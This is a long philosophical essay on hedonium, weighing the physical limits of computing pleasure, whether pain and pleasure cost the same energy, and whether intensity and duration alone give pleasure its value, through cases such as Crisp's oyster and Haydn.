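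### Why the computing gain is an upper bound

Real operations erase more than one bit. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal 20-watt computer would perform about 10²¹ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁹ with multipliers designed like today's. The computing gain then falls from seven million to a million in the first case and 10,000 in the second. If a brain needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, the gain with today's multiplier designs falls to 100.

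Existing computers don't come close to the limit either. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the energy of a single switching operation at roughly 10,000 times the minimum. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), calls closing this gap an extraordinarily hard engineering problem. A working system would also use energy to store data, move it and repair itself.

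A civilization would also have to get rid of its waste heat. To radiate the Sun's whole output at room temperature, it would need a surface area equal to that of a sphere with nearly twice the radius of Earth's orbit. If it ran its computers at a tenth of that temperature, erasing a bit would take a tenth as much energy, but the radiators would need ten thousand times the area.

The gain could even be close to zero. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates that the brain can perform up to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, each involving 128 bits. An ideal computer would need 2.4 watts for that, and the paper attributes only about 3 of the brain's watts to computing and communication. The rest keeps the brain warm and its cells alive. On these figures, the brain's computing is already close to the efficiency limit, though an ideal computer would use about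 an eighth of the brain's total power.

That estimate is an outlier, and other measurements make it hard to believe. According to *Information thermodynamics* (2024), a synapse uses about 5 million kT to acquire one bit during learning. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) calculates that one nerve impulse uses enough energy for almost eight billion erasures. An impulse does more than erase one bit, since it can reach thousands of synapses, but it is unlikely to do eight billion times more. Riedel also thinks brains are very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit.

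Carlsmith estimates how much computation it takes to match what a brain can do, and reproducing its feelings may take more. If pleasure depends on details of neurons that don't affect behavior, the computer has to simulate those details too.

Landauer's limit applies only to computers that erase information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it can avoid nearly all erasures. Riedel says converting a program to this form slows it by a factor of about two or three at worst. The machine would still have to erase some bits to take in new data and correct errors, but in principle it could exceed the seven-million-fold gain. No one has built a reversible computer that does useful work at anything like this efficiency.

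Erasing a bit takes less energy in a colder universe, so Anders Sandberg and colleagues proposed that advanced civilizations might be lying dormant until the same energy could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) replies that the basic resource is negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy, or disorder, falls short of its maximum. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of information at any temperature. The universe is currently full of hot and cold objects that could absorb the entropy, so waiting gains a civilization nothing until it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up the temperature differences. Strictly speaking, an engineer should therefore try to maximize pleasure per bit of negentropy rather than per joule.

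### The comparison with "Astronomical Waste"

The best-known calculation of this kind is about people, and hedonium plays no part in it. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asks how many worthwhile lives are lost while humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumes 10¹³ stars, computers that get 10⁴² operations per second from each star, and 10¹⁷ operations per second for each simulated mind:

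10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds

If each life lasts a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer per second. Bostrom also estimates that with ten billion people in ordinary bodies around each star, the loss would still be over ten trillion lives per second.

Bostrom concludes that technology should advance as safely as possible rather than as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes less than 1 percent of the available time, while extinction wastes all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. (The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that many writers now use that phrase for the loss from never expanding at all.) The argument doesn't depend on hedonism, since Bostrom allows that relationships, character and beauty may be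 part of what makes the lost lives good.

Bostrom's 10⁴² operations per star would run 10²⁵ digital minds. Around a star like the Sun, each mind would have about 38 watts, nearly twice what a living brain uses. So the digital minds outnumber his biological people because they use all of the starlight, while ten billion people would leave almost all of it unused.

Suppose instead that people lived in orbiting habitats that captured all the sunlight. A human body uses about 100 watts, so if crops turn about 1 percent of sunlight into food, each person needs about 10,000 watts of sunlight. Bostrom's digital minds would then outnumber people by a factor of about 260. If the minds ran on the ideal computer, which needs about three millionths of a watt per mind, the factor would be about 3.5 billion. A civilization that chose living people over equally happy digital minds would therefore get between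 a few thousandths and a few ten-billionths of the possible total happiness. This range is a better guide to what is at stake in choosing hedonium than 1.7 × 10²², because most of that figure comes from using more energy.

### What would count as a hedon

All of these figures are counts of minds. Converting them to amounts of pleasure requires a unit, the hedon, which has no generally accepted definition. Knutsson (2017), in a reply to Shulman, illustrates the difficulty by asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One could call the units "fearons" and "pridons," but the question would still make no sense until someone explained how much fear is in a fearon.

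A leading proposal is that a hedon is the smallest difference in pleasure that a subject can notice. Suppose two minds can feel anything from neutral to the pleasure of a hot bath, but one can distinguish 10 levels in that range and the other 1,000. In the bath, the second has a hundred times as many hedons as the first. An engineer trying to maximize hedons would therefore build minds that are extremely good at noticing small differences in pleasure. Knutsson suspects that some of us would feel such a mind had cheated.

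Adding up pleasure across minds also requires a zero point. Suppose an engineer can use the same energy to build either one mind at level 10 or four minds at level 3 each. The four minds have more pleasure in total, 12 compared with 10. But if she has set the neutral point two levels too low, the true levels are 8 and 1, and the single mind has more, 8 compared with 4. The minds could correctly rank their experiences and say how far apart they are without revealing her mistake. To reveal it, they would also have to know how each experience compares with feeling nothing.

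There may be no correct scale for pleasure. Rachels, in *Hedonic Value*, argues that being hedonically better is not a transitive relation, meaning that one experience can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. "Greater than" is transitive for numbers, so if Rachels is right, no assignment of hedons to experiences could represent every comparison, and "the greatest sum of pleasure" might not refer to anything. Most philosophers find it easier to doubt the proposed counterexamples to transitivity than to give it up.

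Shulman suggests that data on agents' choices, or on how many neurons an experience involves, could be used to compare pleasure with pain. Knutsson objects that counting the neurons behind equal amounts of pleasure and pain requires already knowing which amounts are equal. Choices are more promising. If someone will accept a minute of toothache for an hour of music, but not for 59 minutes, that gives an exchange rate for that person. But another person could have the same experiences and a different exchange rate, and this method gives no rate for a device that can't choose.

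### The greatest sum and the highest peak

Knutsson points out that the definition of hedonium doesn't imply ecstasy beyond anything a human has felt, though people often picture it that way. Knutsson's reason is that a hedonistic utilitarian wants the largest sum of pleasure, and many mild pleasures could add up to more than a few intense ones.

Suppose that any mind costs 100 units of energy just to exist, and that making it feel pleasure of a given intensity costs the square of that intensity. With a million units of energy, an engineer could build any of these:

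| Intensity of pleasure | Cost of each mind | Number of minds | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| 10 | 200 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 99 | 9,900 |

The middle design yields the most pleasure per unit of energy. The mildest minds use too much of their energy just to exist, and the most intense ones need too much for each additional unit of pleasure. If each additional unit took less energy, say one unit, the most intense design would be best. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so hedonium could feel like anything from mild contentment to rapture.

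### Whether pain and pleasure cost the same

Shulman uses H for the number of hedons that a joule of hedonium yields, and D for the number of "dolors," or units of pain, that a joule of dolorium yields. He expects H to equal D. Pain and pleasure both seem to involve conscious reflection, memory and decision-making, so the machinery for each should use about the same amount of energy.

He grants that animals may feel pain more intensely than pleasure. A fatal injury ends an animal's chances of reproducing, while a single act of mating adds only a little to them, so natural selection would tend to make injury feel worse than sex feels good. But an engineer building hedonium doesn't have to keep an animal out of danger, so she can make the pleasure as intense as she likes.

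In the comments on *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, the essayist Gwern Branwen objected that many more physical states are deadly than healthy, so one might expect more painful mental states than pleasant ones. Stimulating a nerve is enough to cause horrific pain, while pleasure is hard to induce. If pleasure is an orderly, low-entropy state and pain a disorderly one, pleasure should also take more energy to create and maintain.

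Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to bodily disorder, but an engineer need not do the same. Damage happens at a particular spot where a nerve can detect it, while good things are harder to identify, so animals have more direct wiring for pain. Branwen replied that a mind that wants the outside world to be a certain way, and receives true information about it, can be satisfied only if someone arranges the world that way. This is a good point about such minds, but sealed hedonium gets its pleasure from its own internal states, so that pleasure doesn't depend on the outside world.

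Branwen's claim that pleasant states are rare is more relevant to designing hedonium than to running it. If few arrangements of matter feel good, an engineer will have to search longer to find one, but she can then copy it without searching again. Knutsson notes that Shulman's equation leaves out the resources needed to create the hardware and software, and dolorium could need fewer. A civilization converting a whole galaxy would spend a negligible share of its resources on one search. For a civilization with few resources or little time, the difference could determine whether it makes hedonium or dolorium.

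Evidence from animals supports an asymmetry between pleasure and suffering, though not necessarily the one that matters here. In *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, Shriver argues that the two depend on different brain systems and relate differently to desire. Berridge's experiments on dopamine-depleted rats suggest that pleasure can occur without desire, but suffering seems harder to separate from the desire to escape it. Rats with reduced activity in the anterior cingulate, a region involved in the unpleasantness of pain, stop avoiding places where they receive painful stimulation. Shriver also cites a 56-day diary study in which people reported more negative than positive feeling on days when outside raters judged the good and bad events to be about equal.

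Shulman can accept all of this as a description of animals that evolved. Shriver's claim about desire would constrain an engineer only if the connection held in every possible mind, and he limits it to psychology like ours. Even if it did hold in every mind, it might favor hedonium, because dolorium would have to include a desire to escape, while hedonium could omit desire. Shriver instead concludes that perhaps no amount of extra pleasure for the already happy could justify causing intense suffering. Someone could accept that moral claim and still think that H equals D.

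In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding questions whether the greatest pleasure can match the worst suffering. On a view that goes back to Epicurus, the greatest pleasure is the complete absence of pain, so nothing is better than being perfectly untroubled. Vinding cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who has often experienced intense bliss but still denies that pleasure is anything positive. Shulman thinks people undervalue extreme pleasure because they have little experience of it, but Vinding answers that few people have experienced the worst suffering either.

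A lower peak intensity for pleasure wouldn't by itself refute Shulman, because H and D measure efficiency. Pain could be a thousand times as intense as any pleasure and still require the same energy per unit. But if Epicurus was right that pleasure is only the absence of pain, H is zero. A perfectly contented mind would then be no better than a rock, and there would be no reason to make hedonium. Shriver's evidence counts against this view, since the brain's hedonic hotspots are distinct from the regions that make pain unpleasant. The evidence isn't decisive, because a rat that licks its lips could be enjoying relief from a craving.

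### How much a little dolorium would matter

Suppose a civilization has 100 units of energy for optimized matter and each unit of hedonium yields one hedon. The table shows pleasure minus pain when some of the energy goes to dolorium by mistake or malice.

| Yield of dolorium | No dolorium | 1% dolorium | 10% dolorium | Share at which the total reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = H | 100 | 98 | 80 | 50% |
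| D = 10 × H | 100 | 89 | −10 | 9.1% |
| D = 100 × H | 100 | −1 | −910 | 0.99% |

If H equals D, Shulman's optimism makes sense. He thinks even weak benevolence, or a few agents who turn themselves into hedonium for their own enjoyment, could lead to more hedonium than dolorium. If D is a hundred times H, a civilization would have to keep dolorium below 1 percent of its output to do better than an empty universe.

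The second row also describes someone who accepts that H equals D but considers a unit of pain ten times as bad as a unit of pleasure is good. Knutsson complains that talk of hedonium and dolorium mixes up disagreement over whether H equals D with disagreement over how to weigh pain against pleasure. Better engineering data could settle the first disagreement, if hedons had a definition, but not the second.

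A civilization could produce dolorium through deliberate cruelty, threats between rival factions, or accident. If reward were pleasure, for example, the undetectable subtraction that makes the reward in Daswani and Leike's loop negative would turn every copy into dolorium. A 1 percent chance that the whole design is inverted has the same expected value as a certainty of 1 percent dolorium. That value is 98 if D equals H, and 89 if D is ten times H. Someone who cares only about expected totals would treat the two as equally good, even though only the first risks filling the galaxy with dolorium.

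## Deciding whether intensity and duration are all that count

Counting hedons per joule assumes that the value of a pleasure depends only on how strong it is and how long it lasts. If that is right, the best hedonium may be one mildly pleasant sensation that stays the same for billions of years. Many philosophers, including some hedonists, think such an existence would be worth less than one good human life. They would want hedonium to feel more like listening to a symphony, or to keep changing, and either would probably take more energy.

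### Bentham's measure

Bentham listed seven things to consider when weighing a pleasure: its intensity, its duration, how certain it is, how soon it will come, whether it will lead to more pleasure, whether pain will follow it, and how many people it will reach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on hedonism notes that only intensity and duration make a pleasure better in itself for the person who has it. The others help people predict an action's effects or count who benefits. Bentham did not rank refined pleasures higher, and held that the parlor game push-pin is as valuable as music and poetry if it gives as much pleasure.

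On this quantitative view, a minute of pleasure at intensity 40 is worth ten minutes at intensity 4. Nelson (2020) describes an especially austere version, in which all pleasures are good and feel fundamentally alike. A quantitative hedonist can also accept that pleasures feel different but hold that these differences add no value.

An engineer who agreed with Bentham would find the intensity that yields the most pleasure per joule and keep the pleasure at that level. She might have to vary the stimulation, because a device that adapts, like Daswani and Leike's reward learner, would stop enjoying a constant input. But she would value the variety only as a way to keep the pleasure constant.

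### The mollusc and the composer

In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus, who has been defending pleasure, to imagine a life of perfect pleasure lived with the mind of an oyster. Such a creature would have no knowledge or forethought and could not appreciate its pleasure. Protarchus gives up his position. Hedonists usually reply that pleasure is a conscious experience, so a sensation the oyster isn't aware of isn't pleasure. This answers only part of the objection, because a creature could be fully aware of its pleasure and forget it a second later. Bostrom's AI would make creatures like that if it left out memory to save resources.

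The philosopher Roger Crisp wrote a version in which the oyster does feel pleasure. In a passage from his *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), reproduced online by BLTC Research, an angel offers a soul a choice between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who dies at seventy-seven. The other is the life of an oyster, with only mild sensual pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

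Suppose Haydn gets 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster gets 1. Over his 77 years, Haydn gets 77,000 units, which the oyster matches after 77,000 years. After a million years, the oyster has had 13 times as much pleasure as Haydn. With different figures, the oyster would still overtake Haydn, but at a different time.

The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart accepted this kind of result in *The Nature of Existence* (1927). *Oysters and Experience Machines* (Kraut 2017) describes his comparison between two lives. One is a human life of a million years, filled with knowledge, virtue and love as well as pleasure. The other is an "oyster-like" life with a tiny surplus of pleasure over pain. McTaggart held that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and eventually a million times better. At the rates above, it would take a billion years to equal the human life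 and 10¹⁵ years to be a million times better.

McTaggart counted knowledge, virtue and love as goods, so hedonism alone can't explain the result. It follows from treating all goods as amounts that add up over time. He had defended that assumption in *The Individualism of Value* (1908), arguing that the separate values in the universe can be added together but form an aggregate rather than a unity. A more recent blog post, *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, recommends being an eternal oyster.

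An engineer faces the same choice with energy instead of time. If Haydn's mind runs on 20 watts, like an ordinary brain, and the oyster's runs on less than a thousandth of that, the energy needed for Haydn's 77 years would produce more pleasure if she used it to run the oyster's mind.

Most people would choose Haydn anyway, but it is hard to know how much weight to give that preference. Nobody can picture 77,000 years, and people who try tend to imagine getting bored, which never happens to the oyster. Those who choose Haydn also give the same answer for 77 million years. They may be ignoring the number, or they may have considered it and think it makes no difference.

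### Higher pleasures

Critics dismissed Bentham's view as a doctrine fit for swine. John Stuart Mill, his student, answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. Higher pleasures, such as those of opera, philosophy and acting well, belong to the mind, and lower ones belong to the body. Mill would judge between two pleasures by asking people who know both. He claimed that these competent judges "would not resign" a higher pleasure for any quantity of a lower one, as quoted by Davies in *Rethinking ‘Higher’ and ‘Lower’ Pleasures*.

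Taken literally, this means that the smallest amount of a higher pleasure beats any amount of a lower one, but people don't choose that way. Michael Hauskeller and Kristin Schaupp object that most of us would not give up chocolate or sex even for more reading or opera. *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism* replies that they read Mill uncharitably and fault him for failing to show something he may never have meant to show. In *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, Crisp and Kringelbach (2017) argue that recent neuroscience counts against the distinction itself. But the two kinds of pleasure could differ in value even if the same brain systems produced both.

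Mill's test is also hard to apply to hedonium, because no competent judge has experienced pleasure as an oyster would. An engineer could build a mind that feels only a bare pulse of pleasure for an hour and then regains its other faculties. But if that mind can remember the hour well enough to judge it, the pulse may have felt different than it would to a device with no memory.

Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, gives a more modest reading of Mill, in which quality and quantity trade off, as they do with wine. Saunders thinks this helps Mill answer problems like the oyster. But it doesn't help if the exchange rate is fixed, because the oyster still catches up. If quality makes each of Haydn's years count 100 times as much, the oyster needs 7.7 million years instead of 77,000. Van der Deijl (2018), in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?*, makes the same point against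 two other defenders of quality, Guy Fletcher and Wendy Donner.

To deny that an oyster's life could match a human's if it lasted long enough, a hedonist needs lexical superiority, the claim that enough of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one. The name comes from dictionaries, where a word that begins with "a" comes before one that begins with "b", whatever letters follow. Kraut, who accepts lexical superiority but not hedonism, argues that a student who writes many C papers doesn't become better than one who writes fewer A papers by writing more of them. He thinks the superiority of human goods needs no explanation, because our experience of both higher and lower goods makes it self-evident.

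A hedonist has to explain why higher pleasures are better, because she holds that pleasure is the only good. If they are better because they are more pleasant, they would have to be infinitely more pleasant. Jonathan Riley reads Mill that way, and Geoffrey Scarre objects that poetry plainly doesn't feel infinitely more pleasant than sex. If they are better because they are noble or intelligent, then nobility or intelligence matters too, as G. E. Moore argued. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the hedonist's best reply is that there are several basic kinds of pleasure, and that being of a certain kind adds to a pleasure's value. This view is consistent, but van der Deijl doubts that a hedonist can say why one kind should count for more without appealing to something other than pleasure.

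Feldman's proposal has the same problem. He imagines Porky, who spends his whole life in a pigsty enjoying obscene sexual activities, and suggests that pleasure is worth more when its object deserves it. On that view, an engineer would make her subjects adore a great painting instead of a patch of gray. But subjects who loved the patch just as much would feel just as pleased, so the extra value would come from something the subjects don't feel.

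### Sixty-six small steps

Lexical superiority faces another problem even if someone can explain it, because Haydn's life could be changed into the oyster's in small steps. Each step would make the experience slightly simpler, perhaps by dulling one instrument or blurring one memory. Suppose each step also makes each year a tenth less pleasant but the life twice as long. Most people would find any one of these trades attractive. After 66 steps, the pleasure has fallen from 1,000 units a year to just under 1, and the life lasts about 6 × 10²¹ years. If every life in the series is better than the one before it, the oyster's life at the end is better than Haydn's.

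Someone who accepts lexical superiority has to say where the series goes wrong. At some step, a barely noticeable loss might be so serious that no extra length makes up for it, though it is hard to believe that one slightly duller instrument could matter so much. Alternatively, if Rachels is right that "better than" is not transitive, the last life need not be better than the first.

In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) defends a strong form of lexical superiority in a related case, the comparison of many excellent lives with a much larger number of lives barely worth living. He holds that when things differ in quality, we can often compare them only imprecisely. If that is true here, then at some steps the simpler life is neither better nor worse than the richer one, nor exactly equal to it, and the chain of "betters" breaks. In *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the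 (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, Fanciullo argues that Parfit's view still has objectionable implications. Imprecision makes the break less abrupt, but there must still be a first step at which more time stops making the simpler life better, and it is unclear what would be special about that step.

If higher pleasures are lexically superior, hedonium has to be rich enough to count as higher. Above that threshold, quantity matters again, so the engineer would look for the qualifying experience that takes the fewest resources to produce. She would then repeat that experience, which might be something like hearing a symphony, and would have no reason to produce a different one.

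### Pleasures that stop adding up

A hedonist who doesn't rank kinds of pleasure can still deny that the oyster's pleasures keep adding value. Kraut considers the suggestion that the oyster has no idea of itself as something that lasts. It may want to eat now, but it doesn't want to eat tomorrow. On this view, it has one good now and another later, but never has more good over time. It would be strange for a supporter of the total view to refuse on these grounds to add up one oyster's pleasures, because she already adds the pleasures of separate subjects who know nothing of each other.

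Kraut also considers whether the oyster's pleasure might count for less and less as its life goes on. Suppose each year of it is worth 0.01 percent less than the year before. The total then never exceeds 10,000 units, and Haydn stays ahead forever. But if the drop is 0.001 percent a year, the limit is 100,000 units, and the oyster passes Haydn after about 147,000 years. So the answer depends on a rate that nobody knows how to measure. Van der Deijl asks why the value should fall at all when the oyster's pleasure in year 50,000 is just as strong as in year 1.

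According to van der Deijl, Bramble answers that a purely repeated pleasure, one that brings nothing new in pleasantness into a person's life, adds nothing to her lifetime welfare. Porky keeps having the same kind of pleasure, so on this view most of it adds nothing to Porky's lifetime welfare. Bramble compares pleasure to colorfulness. A tiny copy of a bright Jackson Pollock painting is more colorful than a huge, nearly black Mark Rothko, and enlarging the Rothko would not make it more colorful.

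Van der Deijl thinks this is a better account of what makes a life good than of pleasure. A meal of many small dishes that taste fine may be better than a large helping of one's favorite food, but it isn't more pleasant. Bramble's rule also seems too strict for ordinary life. It implies that if this morning's coffee tastes exactly as good as yesterday's, it adds nothing except through its effects, such as keeping the drinker awake. A parallel rule for pain would be very hard to accept, because it would imply that the second of two identical days of torture does the victim no further harm. If the rule applies only to pleasure, Bramble needs a reason to treat pain differently.

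For an engineer who accepts the rule, a flat pulse is worth no more than its first moment, and a symphony on a loop is worth no more than its first performance. She should therefore build a sequence that never repeats, in which the pleasantness is always new, not just the state of the machine. New states are easy to produce. A device with 100 on-off features could go through a different combination every second for 4 × 10²² years, and so could a simple counter. But if all pleasures feel alike, as in the view Nelson describes, there may be no new ones left after the subject has felt each level of intensity once.

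Erasing a subject's memory would not make a repeated pulse of pleasure count as new, because Bramble's rule concerns what the subject has experienced, not what it remembers. But an engineer could give the same pulse once to each of a trillion short-lived minds, and it would be new to every one. So on the total view, Bramble's rule favors Haydn over one long-lived oyster but gives a civilization little reason not to make trillions of oysters.

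### Richness as part of pleasure

Crisp's own solution is to reject the division between quality and quantity. If one experience is more enjoyable than another, he says, they must differ in some way, and intensity and duration are only two of the ways they can differ. The oyster's life gets more enjoyable the longer it lasts, but it may never become as enjoyable as Haydn's. Haydn's life would then be better even if pleasure is the only good.

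Van der Deijl finds this confusing, because feelings happen at particular times. If the oyster feels the same every year, it gets the same pleasure every year, and the total must eventually exceed any finite amount. Crisp could reply that the enjoyableness of a life is not the sum of the enjoyment at each moment in it, but he would then have to say what else it depends on. He does suggest that appreciating aesthetic values could make some enjoyments discontinuously more valuable than bodily ones. Van der Deijl objects that those values would then matter as well as pleasure.

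A more modest version, on which rich experiences might just be more pleasant from moment to moment, avoids this problem. Kraut observes that someone listening to music hears each note in the light of what came before and what she expects next, so a second of music could contain more to enjoy than a second in a warm bath. If this raised Haydn's pleasure from 1,000 units a year to 10,000, the oyster would need 770,000 years to catch up, which hardly matters to the philosophical puzzle. It would matter a great deal to an engineer, because the oyster's mind would now have to run on less than 0.002 watts, instead of 0.02, to be the better use of energy. A committed Benthamite would then have to measure whether simple or rich experiences produce more pleasure for the energy used, and could end up making hedonium out of rich ones.

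### Value in experience beyond pleasure

One could make richness count by defining "pleasure" as whatever is valuable in experience. Van der Deijl rejects this definition, using an example from Smuts. In Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage*, a husband who is leaving his wife shows her a picture of his new lover. Smuts wants the experience of watching the scene but finds nothing pleasant in it. Someone who chooses this film over a cheerful one seems to give up some pleasure for something beautiful and moving, but under this definition they would only be trading one pleasure for another.

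Van der Deijl therefore uses "pleasure" to mean only how good an experience feels, and argues that experience can also be valuable for its novelty, its beauty, the understanding it gives people of themselves, or the compassion in it. His example is people with Alzheimer's disease who are stuck in a joyful mood. They may feel more pleasure than most of us, but they seem to have lost something important, the ability to connect their experiences and make sense of them.

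Kraut reaches a similar view by imagining a three-year-old who enters Robert Nozick's experience machine, which can give people any experience they choose. She asks for two years of tasting chocolate cake. She comes out at five and, having never known anything better, asks for two more years. Kraut thinks she is missing a great deal because her experience is so narrow. The illusion isn't the problem, since a child who did nothing but eat real cake, without ever getting sick, would be missing just as much. A flat pulse would be an even narrower experience than tasting cake.

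Hedonists reply that novelty, beauty and compassion seem good in themselves only because they reliably bring pleasure. That is a reasonable suspicion, since it is hard to imagine a life without any of them and believe it is just as pleasant. But it doesn't explain why the child's choice still looks bad to people who accept that she enjoys every bite.

On van der Deijl's own theory, up to a certain level of welfare, the balance of pleasure over pain determines how well someone's life goes. Above that level, the other values count for more and more, as long as the experience contains some pleasure. The oyster can reach that level but can't rise above it.

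Accepting this theory means giving up hedonism. Crisp suggests that a hedonist could accept other values as long as nothing is good without pleasure, but van der Deijl is right that pleasure could be necessary for value without being the only thing that adds to it. Bread needs flour, but other things can also make one loaf better than another. Someone who gives up hedonism can still hold the wider claim, shared by Kraut and van der Deijl, that only experience matters to welfare.

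The oyster case is also a problem for the theory. Van der Deijl asked hedonists why the same pleasure should stop adding value, but he must answer the same question about his own limit on bare pleasure. And if the oyster gets one faintly new taste every century, it has some novelty along with its pleasure, so its welfare can rise above the limit. A long enough oyster life will then again contain more welfare than Haydn's, unless the value of novelty is also limited.

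An engineer who gave up hedonism for this view could still optimize. She would build minds that experience as much beauty, understanding and compassion as possible per joule, which would make her product a kind of utilitronium instead of hedonium. It could still be a sealed device, because only the experience of compassion would count, and imaginary friends could supply that. (Whether real friends are worth more is a question about goods that are not experiences.)

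### Pulse, symphony or sequence

The table compares three devices that use the same energy, each with a single subject. The amounts of pleasure are invented and are based on the assumption that richness and variety both use extra energy.

| Design | Units of pleasure | If only quantity counts | If higher pleasures are lexically superior | If repeated pleasures add nothing | On van der Deijl's theory |
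|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pulse | 1,000,000 | Best | Worst | Only the first moment counts | Reaches the limit and stops |
| One symphony on a loop | 10,000 | 1% of the best | Best | Only the first performance counts | Passes the limit, with little novelty |
| Music that never repeats | 1,000 | 0.1% of the best | Second | Best | Probably best |

If an engineer builds the pulse and quality matters, she ends up with something worth less than one composer's life, and she can't learn this from the device. If she builds the endless music and Bentham was right, she loses 99.9 percent of the possible value, but her subjects still have good lives by anyone's standard. If she can't decide, she could put a third of the energy into each design. As long as value is proportional to the energy used, this would achieve at least a third of the best possible result under any of the first three views.

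## Deciding whether pleasure has value apart from a life or a person

The pulse, the looped symphony and the endless music each had a single subject who lasted as long as the device did. Hedonium might have no such subject. If the most efficient way to produce pleasure is to create a mind for one second, delete it and create another, an engineer who wants as much pleasure as possible will do that. Her galaxy would be full of pleasure, but no mind in it would last long enough to have what we call a life.

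A critic addressing effective altruists has turned this possibility into an argument against hedonism. At present, only people and other animals feel pleasure. They persist through time, and many of them remember and plan. Anyone who wants more pleasure therefore has to improve such lives or create more of them, so aiming at pleasure and aiming at happy lives lead to much the same actions. The two aims will lead to different actions once engineers can make momentary pleasures that aren't part of a longer life. Writers on the far future don't always notice the difference. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, for instance, counts worthwhile lives and seems to assume that maximizing their number would maximize welfare.

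In one of the critic's examples, a computer simulates the state of mind of a man about to propose to his girlfriend, then his experience of hearing her say yes, and then runs the same few seconds again. He never marries her, and although he may remember falling in love, that never happened either. The loop contains a lot of pleasure and takes far less computing than simulating the whole relationship each time.

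Giving simulated people company may also be an inefficient use of computing power. In an online game, the server has to tell every player what each nearby player is doing, so its work grows much faster than the number of players. Simulated people who live together would have to keep track of each other too. If a thousand of them each keep a mental picture of all the others, the computer has to maintain 999,000 pictures. It would maintain none for a thousand people who each live alone with some trees and rocks. Even if the solitary people were a little less happy, the engineer might produce more pleasure in total by simulating them, because the same computer could run many more.

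Suppose, as an extreme case, that the experience yielding the most pleasure per unit of computing is that of a butterfly sipping nectar. For a hedonist who accepts the total view, the best possible universe would then consist of that experience, repeated as many times as physics allows. The critic would prefer one mildly satisfied Socrates to that universe. Anyone who agrees has to give up the claim that pleasure is all that makes happy lives worth creating.

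### Whether pleasure would bring a life with it

A hedonist could reply that the butterfly universe is impossible. Perhaps feeling pleasure requires consciousness, and consciousness requires awareness of oneself over time, or beliefs, or plans. Armstrong reached a similar conclusion by asking what gives a program's symbols their meaning. If the hedonist is right, the future with the most pleasure would contain something like lives.

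The critic answers with a comparison to gross domestic product. Suppose an official who believes that GDP is what ultimately matters is asked about a country with an enormous GDP where everyone is miserable. He replies that this could never happen, because GDP and welfare always go together. If he admits that he would choose welfare if it did happen, GDP was never what he cared about most. Likewise, if a hedonist admits that the butterflies would be a bad use of the universe if they were possible, then pleasure isn't what she ultimately values, whatever scientists discover about consciousness.

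This is a good answer to a hedonist who makes that admission, but a hedonist who would choose the butterflies has nothing to retract. She can also question how well people judge the case. If butterflies can barely feel anything, someone who imagines a universe of them is probably imagining very little pleasure, and is right to be unimpressed.

It wouldn't help the hedonist much if simulations felt nothing, since a skilled engineer could presumably make momentary pleasures in living tissue too.

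The critic grants that a hedonist can successfully reply that pleasure counts only when it is part of something like a human life. But she then has to explain why the life is necessary, and her explanation will probably be that something else about lives is good. If she says that only beings with beliefs and plans count, the pleasures of some animals become worthless. The worst problem is that if the pleasure of a one-second mind is worth nothing, its pain would seem to be harmless. A civilization could then fill a galaxy with one-second agonies without doing anything bad, which hardly anyone would accept. She could apply the restriction to pleasure alone, but, like Bramble, she would need a reason to treat pain differently.

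### What the value belongs to

Sidgwick would have had some sympathy for the hedonist who chooses the butterflies. He held that the ultimate good is desirable consciousness. He also asked why, if a person is just a series of connected feelings, as David Hume thought, one part of the series should care about a later part any more than about somebody else's feelings. This question makes his view of the ultimate good more attractive.

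In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit defended reductionism about persons, the view that a person's existence consists in nothing more than a body, a brain and a series of related mental and physical events. Similarly, France's existence consists in nothing more than certain people living together in certain ways on a certain territory. If persons are like that, the boundary between two lives is less deep than it seems. Parfit thought this made it more plausible to focus more on experiences and less on the people who have them.

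Reductionism gives hedonium only limited support. Something can consist in other facts and still matter, as a marriage consists in facts about two people and matters a great deal to them. Parfit himself thought that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as remembering what one did and carrying out what one intended. A reductionist could value these connections and value a one-second mind less because it has none.

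On a rival view, pleasure is good because it is good for somebody. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell (2015) describes two utilitarians who would relieve Bob's agony for different reasons. The "utility fundamentalist" wants the universe to contain less pain, while the "welfarist" acts for Bob's sake. Chappell then supposes that both come to believe a certain pain is good for Bob in itself. The welfarist would no longer see any reason to relieve that pain except for its effects, but the fundamentalist would still want it gone.

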